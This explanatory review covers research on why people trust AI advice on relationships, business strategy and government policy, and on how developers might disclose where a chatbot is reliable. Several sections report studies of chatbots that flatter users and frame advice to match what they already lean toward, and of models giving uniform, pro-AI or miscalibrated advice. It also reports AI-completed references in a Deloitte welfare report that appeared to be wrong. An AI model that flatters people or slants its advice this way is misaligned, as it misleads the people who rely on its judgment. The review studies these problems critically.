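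The comfort doesn't seem to bring wider benefits. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the flattering AI made people no humbler about their opinions and no more likely to feel understood by others than the neutral AI did. The flattering AI's users were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group.

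In another experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore choose an adviser for reasons other than its ability, and may keep using a chatbot without believing its advice is the best available.

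Trust also grows with use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their ratings of its competence rose by 0.14 points per session, and they felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. This happened whether or not the chatbot had information about them from earlier conversations or a survey.

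Five days is too short to find out whether most relationship advice works, so people's confidence probably grew more than their evidence justified. They could still have learned, for instance, that the chatbot followed a complicated story and made sensible suggestions. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. But everyone in the study had agreed to talk to a chatbot every day, so they may have been unusually open to the idea.

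### Whether skill elsewhere explains the trust

None of these experiments varied what people knew about an AI's skill at coding or mathematics. But they show that trust in personal advice can grow without that information, through flattery, repeated use or a show of understanding. In part of their experiment with Gemini 2.0, Kadambi and colleagues varied how well the chatbot seemed to grasp what the user was feeling. Raising this from minimal to maximal increased trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while making the chatbot seem to share the feeling had no effect.

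The second experiment by Cheng and colleagues also counts against the idea that AI's reputation inflates trust in its personal advice. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told that a person had written them. Those participants rated the adviser's capability 0.56 points higher and its morals 1.09 points higher than participants who were told the adviser was an AI. Similarly, in Shekar and colleagues' medical experiment, participants trusted accurate AI answers more when the answers were attributed to a doctor. But Cheng and colleagues published their results in March 2026, before most of the year's famous proofs.

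Luettgau and colleagues found that experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow a chatbot's personal advice. These users may have come to trust chatbots by using them for other tasks, such as fixing code or drafting letters. But people who are inclined to trust chatbots may also use them more.

Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery did more to make people surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship when they saw the adviser as objective. A reputation for skill at mathematics could plausibly make a chatbot seem objective, so that a user takes its agreement about their marriage as impartial. But the researchers measured how objective the adviser seemed without varying it, so their results don't show whether that impression caused the stronger effect or whether mathematics had anything to do with it.

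## Business strategy and management decisions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) reports that AI assistants have spread fastest in software development. Many firms are therefore likely to form their first opinion of AI by watching it write code. Their directors may then ask the same model whether to open in a new city, and even several years of accounts may not show whether its advice was good.

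### Consultants with GPT-4

A 2023 experiment shows how easily skilled people can misjudge what an AI does well. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues compare 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it. GPT-4 was then the most capable model available.

About half the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe, in 18 tasks that included proposing ideas, dividing the market into customer groups and writing a press release. The rest advised the chief executive of an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

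| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe launch: tasks finished | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Choice of brand: correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Choice of brand: coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

AI helped consultants do the work on the shoe faster and better, but it made them about 19 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand. It also made their recommendations, even wrong ones, more persuasive to graders who did not know the right answer. That is a problem for any client, including governments, that buys a report consultants wrote with AI.

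The consultants had little warning that GPT-4 would struggle with one of the assignments, which required combining interviews with figures. Both assignments resembled their daily work, and the researchers had made them about equally complex for people. Each consultant did only one assignment and practised for it without AI, so none of them could compare GPT-4's performance on both or see it fail on a similar case first. They were in much the same position as the walker on Gans's bridge, who knows the average span but not the one ahead.

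Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand problem because GPT-4 got it wrong, and they revised it several times to make sure it would. The result shows what happens when an AI's advice is wrong, but not how often it is wrong in ordinary consulting. Training seemed to make the consultants do worse, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The experiment can't show why the consultants relied on GPT-4, since it did not vary what they knew about the model's other skills.

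*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a later experiment in which AI raised the quality of work by consultants, data analysts and managers by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was 0.82 points on ordinary tasks and 0.27 on agentic tasks, which involve several steps and tool use. Both the smaller gain and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

### Small businesses in Kenya

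In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether businesses do better after following an AI's advice, which consultants' marks don't show. They gave a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a WhatsApp contact that connected them to GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser (*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

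On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports that already weak businesses did nearly 10% worse because of it, while strong ones may have done more than 15% better. The two groups differed in which suggestions they acted on, but did not seem to differ in what they asked or what the AI told them.

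Otis and colleagues attribute this to the owners' judgment. That is plausible, but they did not assign suggestions at random, and owners of struggling shops may also lack the money to carry out the better ones.

A shopkeeper would find it hard to notice such a loss. If sales normally vary by 20% from month to month, a 10% fall looks like a slow season. The researchers could detect the harm only by comparing owners who had the adviser with owners who didn't. This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, because owners acted on advice that left them worse off and had no easy way to find out. It isn't evidence for or against the second, since the owners' trust did not depend on anything the researchers told them about code or mathematics.

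Skill also seems to affect how well people work with AI elsewhere. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, review an evaluation in which the most skilled quarter of workers outperformed an AI agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter in 27%. The evaluation measured workers' skill from the same results, which exaggerates this gap. The less skilled workers' trust in agents rose more with use.

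The review also covers an analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision, so a manager who keeps the final say does not necessarily improve on the AI's recommendation.

### Forecasting a share price and a crowd

Researchers can test business judgment within weeks by checking forecasts. For *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 executives and managers recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to their peers. The researchers found that those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and that their revised forecasts were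 less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

However, everyone forecast the same price, so the experiment tested hundreds of forecasters on only one event. If Nvidia had soared that month, the optimists would have looked right. The overconfidence is a more general worry, and it may have come from the model. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025), Chen, Green and colleagues found that language models forecast that recent trends in share prices will continue, although individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow.

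AI did much better at picking new products. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, took 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and had models predict which would raise more. The projects had started after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read the results. The test worked as follows:

1. A model compared every project with every other one, in both orders, which made 870 comparisons.
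2. The researchers turned its choices into a ranking.
3. After fundraising closed, they compared that ranking with the amounts raised. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relationship.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The human evaluators, who included 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBA training, scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best of them got roughly 60% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining people with models did not beat the best model alone.

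With only 30 projects, Gemini's true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.9, and nobody could have predicted which model would come first. But several other leading models scored above 0.60, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

This counts against the fourth premise, at least for ranking ventures. A manager would have been right to trust a leading model over their own judgment on this task. But raising money is different from building a profitable company, and the models only ranked projects that other people had thought of. They did not have to invent a strategy or respond to a competitor.

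### Fashionable advice

Strategic advice should depend on the firm that asks for it. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested whether advice from LLMs does, using ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GPT-5 (through the API), Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Each model chose 50 times between two options on seven strategic questions, such as whether to offer something distinctive or compete on price.

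Almost all the models preferred distinctive products to low prices, the long term to the short term, and technology that helps workers to technology that replaces them. They varied much more on whether to explore new markets or make the most of existing ones.

The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials with ChatGPT-5 to see whether better prompts would help. On the questions about distinctiveness and helping workers, no change of wording made the model choose its preferred answer even 2% less often. Answers to the other five questions changed more, but mostly because the researchers reversed the order of the options. Describing the company, sometimes in detail, shifted answers by only 11% on average in another 15,000 trials.

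A strong preference for one strategy can be justified. If 80 of 100 firms should avoid competing on price, a good adviser will tell those 80 so. An adviser that tells all 100 the same thing will be right 80 times but wrong for the 20 firms that should compete on price. Romasanta and colleagues did not establish which answer was right for each company, so they can't say how often the models were wrong. The small effect of company details is better evidence of a problem, because firms pay strategists to consider those details. The researchers attribute the models' preference to business writing in the training data, which is a reasonable guess that these trials did not test.

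In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked lists of five recommendations on investments, careers, courses of study and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and in nearly every list of start-up ideas, usually in first place. Those recommendations might be good advice, but the models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11%, compared with 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI.

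In 495 matched pairs, replacing an ordinary job title with an AI one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%, while the actual salaries differed by less than 3%. A firm that used these models to set pay would risk overpaying for jobs with AI titles. The models had no web search and did little or no reasoning before they answered, so a chatbot that can search and reason more might be more accurate.

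### A bakery chain expands

Suppose a chain of 20 bakeries asks its AI whether to open five more in a nearby city. The AI recommends it and forecasts an annual profit of £300,000 by the third year. The chain spends £2 million, and in the third year the new shops earn £240,000. The managers can answer some questions about the advice and not others:

| Question | What the managers can learn |
|---|---|
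| Were the AI's figures for rent and wages right? | Yes or no, within months |
| Did the shops earn what it forecast? | They fell 20% short, which took three years to find out |
| Which of the five sites was best? | A rough answer, from comparing the shops |
| Did the profit come from good advice, cheap flour or an excellent local manager? | Very little |
| Would the £2 million have earned more in the old shops? | Nothing certain, since they never spent it there |
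| What would a rival have done if they had stayed out? | Nothing |

Managers also learn little about whether to take the AI's next recommendation. Suppose that expansions proposed by a good adviser make a profit 70% of the time, and those proposed by a poor one 50% of the time, because a growing market makes many bad ideas profitable. Managers who start at even odds should be 58% sure that the adviser is good after one profitable expansion (0.7/(0.7 + 0.5)). They would need nine in a row to be 95% sure, whereas five successes were enough in the earlier example of a chatbot that fixes programs. If each expansion took three years and the firm tried them one after another, that would take 27 years, and the firm would have replaced the model many times by then.

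Larger firms can learn faster. A chain with 500 shops could try a new layout in 50 of them, chosen at random, and an investor who backs dozens of companies can record how each investment turns out. But even they make only a few decisions as large as buying a competitor.

A rival may receive the same advice. If the city can support £300,000 of bakery profit and two chains open there, each may earn only £150,000. The AI would then have given both chains poor advice, even though it was right about the city.

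How often this happens is unclear. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites field evidence that access to generative AI has produced this kind of uniformity in cryptocurrency markets, and a bargaining study that found no increase in uniformity. Burtch found that code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science site, had become more alike in its wording, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches had become more alike. Contest code is scored, however, so a contestant who tries something different soon learns whether it works, while a firm that ignores the popular strategy may wait years to learn whether it was right.

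### From writing code to setting strategy

No known survey or case study shows that success with AI coding led a firm to give AI more say in its strategy. The link is plausible, and OpenAI encouraged that inference by listing advanced mathematics among the breakthroughs behind GPT-5 when it pitched the model to businesses.

If a board cancelled its own market research, or bought a company against its finance director's advice, because an AI recommended it, that would be better evidence of trust in the AI's judgment than a bigger AI budget. The budget alone would not be enough, because a firm that saves £1 million on programming with tools that cost £200,000 may then buy chatbot licences for its managers expecting only that they will write memos faster.

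Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarises the closest experiment, by Colaiacovo and Koning, with 199 founders of North American technology start-ups, most of which produce software. Some founders read optimistic information about how well AI handles customers' questions, and others read pessimistic information. The optimistic version raised their estimate of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to leave the work to AI alone by about 4.

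Evidence that AI is good at a task can lead managers to delegate more of that same task to it. But founders with similar beliefs about AI's performance differed widely in how much they would delegate. Although the founders use AI heavily, most still wanted someone to watch it. They put their chance of giving the work to a person using AI at 74%, compared with 39% for AI alone.

Firms extend their use of AI to strategy for reasons other than its skill at coding and mathematics. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, in which some learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for it than the rest, concentrated in product development and strategy. Other firms' examples prompted this wider use, and a firm can use AI to prepare a strategy without letting it choose one.

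Companies that introduce AI coding tools one division at a time could test directly whether seeing AI code well makes managers trust its advice on strategy. If the companies chose the order at random, researchers could give the same strategic problem, with a wrong recommendation from the AI, to managers in divisions that have the tools and in divisions still waiting for them, and see which group followed the recommendation more often.

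## Officials who consult chatbots

Ministers and civil servants use chatbots too, and journalists have found out some of what they ask. The best-documented cases involve small questions and paperwork. The evidence is weakest for the most alarming claim, that a chatbot supplied the formula for America's tariffs of April 2025.

### Seven questions from a minister

In March 2025 the British government released the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, after a request from the magazine *New Scientist*. According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, officials first refused the request, then granted it once it was limited to questions he had asked as a minister.

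The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion meant, and asked for simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". The only policy question was why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI.

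ChatGPT listed ten reasons for the slow adoption, including cost, a shortage of skills and a lack of government support, and suggested grants and training programmes. But it cited no evidence and did not identify which reasons mattered most, which a minister would need to know before choosing between grants and training. The question about listeners should have been easier, but ChatGPT gave a download figure for one podcast and nothing to compare it with.

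The records don't show what Kyle did with these answers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later said its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity, and the Scottish Government said its ministers did not use language models for government business.

### False references in a report on welfare

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system the department uses to penalise welfare claimants who don't meet their obligations. The officials consulted a firm rather than a chatbot, but the firm used AI at two stages of the work.

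Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. With the employment department's consent, its team used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's computer code. Just before delivering the report, the team used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI assistant to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the references. The published report contained at least four academic references that appeared to be wrong, including two to supposed books by the same legal scholar.

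A welfare academic noticed errors and told a journalist, who sent an enquiry to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department passed it on to Deloitte. Deloitte's team had been trained to check AI output against its sources, but its review had caught only some of the mistakes. In October 2025 Deloitte apologised and accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000.

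The team used AI for code first and references later, as one would expect if trust had spread from one task to the other. But Deloitte did not connect the two, and people hardly need a high opinion of AI to give it a task as dull as formatting references. Anyone could have checked the references by looking them up, but the team, like the students who followed a computer aid without looking at their gauges, did not. An unsound recommendation in the same report would have been much harder for the academic to spot.

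### Second opinions and a speech

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He consulted them to ask what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite, not because of their record in mathematics or coding.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that the more Kristersson relied on AI for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence in it. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said. Kristersson's spokesperson replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that he used them only for rough guidance. This reply addressed the risk of leaks but not Dignum's concern about AI's influence.

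Dignum was describing how people who trust a chatbot with easy tasks come to trust it with hard ones. That could happen, but Kristersson's interview is not evidence that it had. He described his questions only in general terms, so outsiders know less about his use of chatbots than about Kyle's. Asking what other countries do about parental leave is very different from asking what Sweden should do.

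More recently, in November 2026, the *Mail on Sunday* published photographs that appeared to show an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, consulting ChatGPT on a train before Burnham gave a speech in Cardiff. The newspaper said the aide wanted to make the speech more emotive. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* reports that Downing Street confirmed the aide had asked for comments on a finished draft but said the speech used none of the suggestions. Asking a chatbot for feedback on a speech is less risky than using one to set policy, though bad advice could still embarrass a prime minister.

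### The tariff formula

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on dozens of countries. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* describes them as the rates needed to bring America's trade deficit with each country to zero. Leaving out the sign conventions, the formula is

rate = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m),

where m is what America imports from the country and x is what it exports there. ε is how strongly imports respond to their price, and φ is how much of a tariff reaches that price. The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so make no difference. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) points out that this leaves only the deficit divided by imports.

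For example, if America buys $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $60 billion, the formula gives 40%. The White House then charged about half the calculated rate, with a minimum of 10%, so this country's goods would face a 20% tariff. AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) argues that φ should have been about 0.945, based on the study the administration cited. That would cut the calculated rate to under 11%, and the tariff would fall to the 10% minimum.

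People soon noticed that chatbots could produce a formula much like the one behind Trump's tariffs. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols no one is sure why* (2025) cites a report by The Verge that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave a version of it when asked for an "easy" way to solve trade deficits. Fortune called the use of AI the "best guess so far" about the formula's origin.

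The resemblance is weak evidence that officials used a chatbot, because anyone who wants a quick tariff to close a trade deficit is likely to compare the deficit with imports. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 90% chance that officials would arrive at this formula with a chatbot's help and a 60% chance that they would without it. Someone who thought it 20% likely that they had used a chatbot should raise that to only about 27% after seeing the formula. The resemblance can be strong evidence only if officials would have been unlikely to think of the formula themselves.

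The tariff formula may instead have come from Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser. According to The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025), aides spent weeks preparing options, many of them more sophisticated than the one Trump personally chose. The Post could not establish who had proposed it, but found that it resembled a method Navarro had published during Trump's first term, before ChatGPT existed. The Irish Times' *How a man described as dumber than a sack of bricks* (2025) cites two American newspapers that identified Navarro as the formula's author. Chatbots may even have learned the idea from published work like Navarro's, in which case their answers would resemble the White House formula because both came from the same source.

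The administration did little to clarify who devised the formula. The chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers said someone else in the administration had suggested it, and another adviser pointed to the trade office. But officials might be reluctant to claim such a widely mocked formula, whoever devised it. Saved chats or testimony from someone involved would be much better evidence than these statements.

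Even proof that an official had used a chatbot would not necessarily show that the official trusted it too much. When Axios asked ChatGPT for a tariff that would balance trade, ChatGPT gave the formula but warned of "economic inefficiency, international backlash" and serious harm to the country's own economy. An official who received that answer and used only the formula would have ignored the chatbot's warning.

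### From looking up facts to choosing a policy

The cases involve different uses, with different chances of catching a mistake:

| Use | Example | How an official could check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | Kyle's question about antimatter | Ask a specialist or consult a reference work | A false statement gets into a speech |
| Drafting | Deloitte's references | Compare the text with its sources | A busy reader misses an invented detail |
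| Seeking objections | Kristersson's second opinions | Judge each objection on its merits | The chatbot never raises the most important objection |
| Choosing a policy | The unproven tariff claim | Run a pilot, where one is possible | Many people bear the cost of a mistake nobody can trace |

Asking a chatbot for objections to a plan is among the safer uses, because an official can discard a bad objection. But a minister who has heard five weak objections may wrongly conclude that no strong ones exist.

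An official can also move from one use to another without noticing. Suppose a transport minister asks how other cities have reduced traffic, and the chatbot describes road charges, bus lanes and parking fees. The minister studies all three and picks one, but the chatbot's answer has limited the choice to those three, and the minister may never hear about a fourth option that would have worked better.

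### What public workers do with AI

Surveys suggest that most public sector workers use AI for office work. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. Of these workers, 68% had used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures. In Britain, use had risen from 22% in 2023 to 55%. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read or edit documents. Few used it when working directly with the public.

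The group closest to policymaking worked in legislation and governance. In every region, more of them had used some form of AI than said their organisation had adopted it:

| Region | Had used AI at work | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 51% | 42% |
| EU countries | 57% | 16% |
| United States | 68% | 31% |
| South Africa | 96% | 46% |

These percentages come from only about 40 to 90 people in each region. All respondents came from an online platform whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology, and about a third of respondents worked in education. Still, the gap suggests that many workers chose to use AI on their own and so had to judge its risks themselves. More than half of all respondents said they did not have enough guidance.

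About 80% of users surveyed said generative AI made them more productive, and about 30% said it had raised what others expected of them. If managers respond to faster drafting by asking for more briefings, officials may have no more time to check each one than before. The survey did not measure how often people checked AI's answers or whether they trusted the answers too much.

### Whether officials follow an algorithm

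Experience making official decisions might protect people from automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task.

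Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain this, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The public sample came from nine countries and took part earlier, so nationality or growing familiarity with AI could also account for the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. The cadets were also students making imaginary decisions, whereas American commanders reportedly used an AI system called Maven to speed up real targeting in the 2026 war on Iran.

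Ignoring an algorithm can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian passenger plane. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Decision-makers may also follow advice only when it fits what they already believe. In experiments in the Netherlands, people judged teachers using a prediction of their performance that conflicted with other evidence. People were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But with either source, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. So the prediction seems to have given them a reason to act on a prejudice, and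 the algorithm's reputation didn't explain the difference. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this selective use of advice, but it took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful.

Chatbots could make selective listening easier by adapting their advice to the person asking. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people each worked through ten of 30 decision problems, including whether to support public policies and how to redistribute money. They stated which way they were leaning before making a final decision, and the framing of the model's advice disproportionately favoured that leaning. A finance minister who wants to cut a programme and a health minister who wants to expand it could therefore both arrive at a cabinet meeting with support from the same chatbot.

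A political slant in the model would have a different effect, because it would push both ministers the same way. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political questions with chatbots, and the partisan bias of some chatbots influenced their decisions. The participants were members of the public and many of the topics were unfamiliar to them, whereas ministers usually know more about the policies they decide.

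### Why mistakes in government are different

Suppose 100 local councils ask for advice on the same scheme, and any adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the councils use separate advisers who make mistakes independently, about ten councils will follow bad advice. The other 90 will have done something different, so researchers can compare the results and find the mistake.

Now suppose that all 100 councils ask one chatbot and get the same answer. There is a 10% chance that they all go wrong; otherwise, none does. The average number of mistakes is still ten, but if the chatbot is wrong, no council has tried the alternative, so the mistake is much harder to discover. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because real councils would describe different circumstances and might get different answers, and human advisers also copy each other.

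The people harmed by a mistake usually had no say in choosing the adviser. An Australian who loses a welfare payment did not choose the system that cut it or the consultants who reviewed that system, whereas someone who follows a chatbot's advice about their marriage at least decided to ask it. Longoni and colleagues found that a visible failure can also damage trust in other governments' algorithms.

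Citizens also disagree about what policy should achieve. According to AEI, the tariff formula would be a poor answer even with the right value for φ, because aiming for balanced trade with every country makes no economic sense. Trump wanted to reduce trade deficits with individual countries. A chatbot that never makes an arithmetical error could make such a policy look precise without resolving the main dispute, which is about the policy's goal.

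### The case for asking anyway

Chatbots can still help officials a great deal. Kyle could get a plain explanation of antimatter in seconds, without taking up a scientist's time. A minister's adviser may know how two or three other countries have handled a problem, while a chatbot can suggest examples from dozens for staff to check. AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on some questions, which could help officials estimate a policy's effects.

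A chatbot can also disagree with a leader whose advisers won't. The Washington Post reports that Trump chose his second-term team for loyalty and that it offered little resistance to the tariffs. Two people in the room repeatedly said they favoured whatever the president wanted. ChatGPT, which could not be fired for disagreeing, was more critical in its warning to Axios.

However, this works only if the leader wants to hear criticism and asks for it. Kristersson's habit of asking whether to think the complete opposite is a sensible precaution because it invites the chatbot to argue against him. A leader who describes a favourite plan and asks for comments may get a more sympathetic answer.

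### Rules for staff

Governments mostly allow staff to use AI but hold them responsible for the result. In September 2026 British guidance told civil servants to save energy and money by using AI only when necessary, preferring smaller models and keeping prompts short. It added that they did not need to thank a chatbot. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had the guidance rewritten within days because he wanted civil servants to use AI more. The new version makes staff responsible for any decisions they make using AI and requires them to check its output for inaccuracy and bias (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*). They must also protect sensitive information and use the systems their departments provide. Staff can check a date or a reference more easily than advice on whether to close a hospital.

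Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the media, as Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. The rule keeps chatbots from writing the government's public explanations of policy, but officials could still use them to help form that policy.

Australian departments put more emphasis on who makes the decision. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* reproduces the department's statement that it does not use AI to make decisions affecting people or organisations without human oversight. The prime minister's department has committed to not letting AI make final decisions on government advice and services, according to an AI-written summary in APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*.

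An official can obey that last rule and still rely entirely on a chatbot, by reading its recommendation, finding it persuasive and signing it. A stricter rule would require officials to write down their own view and reasons before consulting the chatbot. Auditors could then see how often its advice changed officials' minds, and whether it did so on matters of fact or on the choice of policy.

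## Telling users where an AI is reliable

Governments that let staff use chatbots mostly leave each official to judge which answers to trust. Developers could help by publishing how reliable a system is at each kind of task, so that people don't have to guess the quality of its advice from the quality of its code. In experiments, this information has sometimes improved people's decisions, but it has also reassured people without helping them decide better. It is easiest to produce for tasks like coding, where users can often check the work themselves.

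### Forms of disclosure

A model card describes what a model is for, how its developer trained it and how it scored on tests. A system card covers the whole product, including its safeguards. Someone who wants advice is unlikely to read either, so a developer could have the chatbot show an accuracy figure with its answer, such as "right on 83% of questions like this", or its confidence in that particular answer.

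New users could also take a short lesson on where the system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term "behavior descriptions" for details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Another option is to offer a separate assistant for each subject. In Lopez and colleagues' smart-home experiment, using separate voices for different rooms seemed to keep people's trust in one room from affecting their trust in another. How the AI is described matters too, as people were less inclined to hand everything to it when Dreyfuss and Raux described it as a "black box".

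Here is what good labels might look like for two uses of the same chatbot, with invented figures:

| | Coding | Relationship advice |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 1,000 repairs to Python programs | No comparable test |
| Result | 830 repairs passed | No accuracy rate exists |
| Known weakness | Only 55 of the 100 longest programs passed | It hears one side and tends to agree with it |
| Tester | An outside laboratory | None |
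| What to do | Run your own tests before using the code | Talk to someone who knows you both, and ask a solicitor about the house |

A programmer can act on the first label by using the chatbot for short programs and checking its long ones more carefully. The second label has useful warnings, but someone deciding whether to leave their spouse would most want to know how often the chatbot's advice is right, and the label doesn't include that figure. More testing wouldn't produce it, because there is no agreed list of right answers to check the advice against.

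### Substitutes for an accuracy rate

A developer could test the advice in a year-long randomised trial. The trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share who are content with their decision. The developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the trial finished. The result would also be an average, which could hide harm to some couples.

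Agreement with experts is quicker to measure but easy to misread. Suppose a counsellor and a chatbot each recommend staying in 70% of cases, without any insight into which couples should stay. They will still agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A label showing 60% agreement would therefore be reporting a result barely above chance, and even 90% could reflect a bias the chatbot shares with counsellors.

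Researchers could also score the chatbot's forecasts of how separated couples will fare. But a reader who sees "82% of forecasts correct" on a relationship label may think 82% of the advice is good.

The remaining option is to tell users that nobody knows how good the advice is. This is easy and honest, but users would be told the same thing about an excellent chatbot and a terrible one, so it can't help them choose between the two.

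### Learning where an AI fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can work out an AI's weaknesses for themselves. Participants worked on a simulated assembly line, where an AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective. They could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, so accepting paid on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

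Marvin's mistakes followed a hidden rule. In one version it failed on every small circle, and one participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and finally all small circles. People did worse when there were two rules to learn or when the objects had more features. In the hardest version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest. The share of people making the best choice stayed near 50% and barely improved with practice.

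A chatbot's mistakes probably resemble that last version, since it can fail on an easy question and succeed on a similar hard one. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless answers, which may overstate how well people learn. Participants saw the result of every choice, but someone asking for advice about their marriage doesn't, so they would need someone else to tell them where the chatbot is unreliable.

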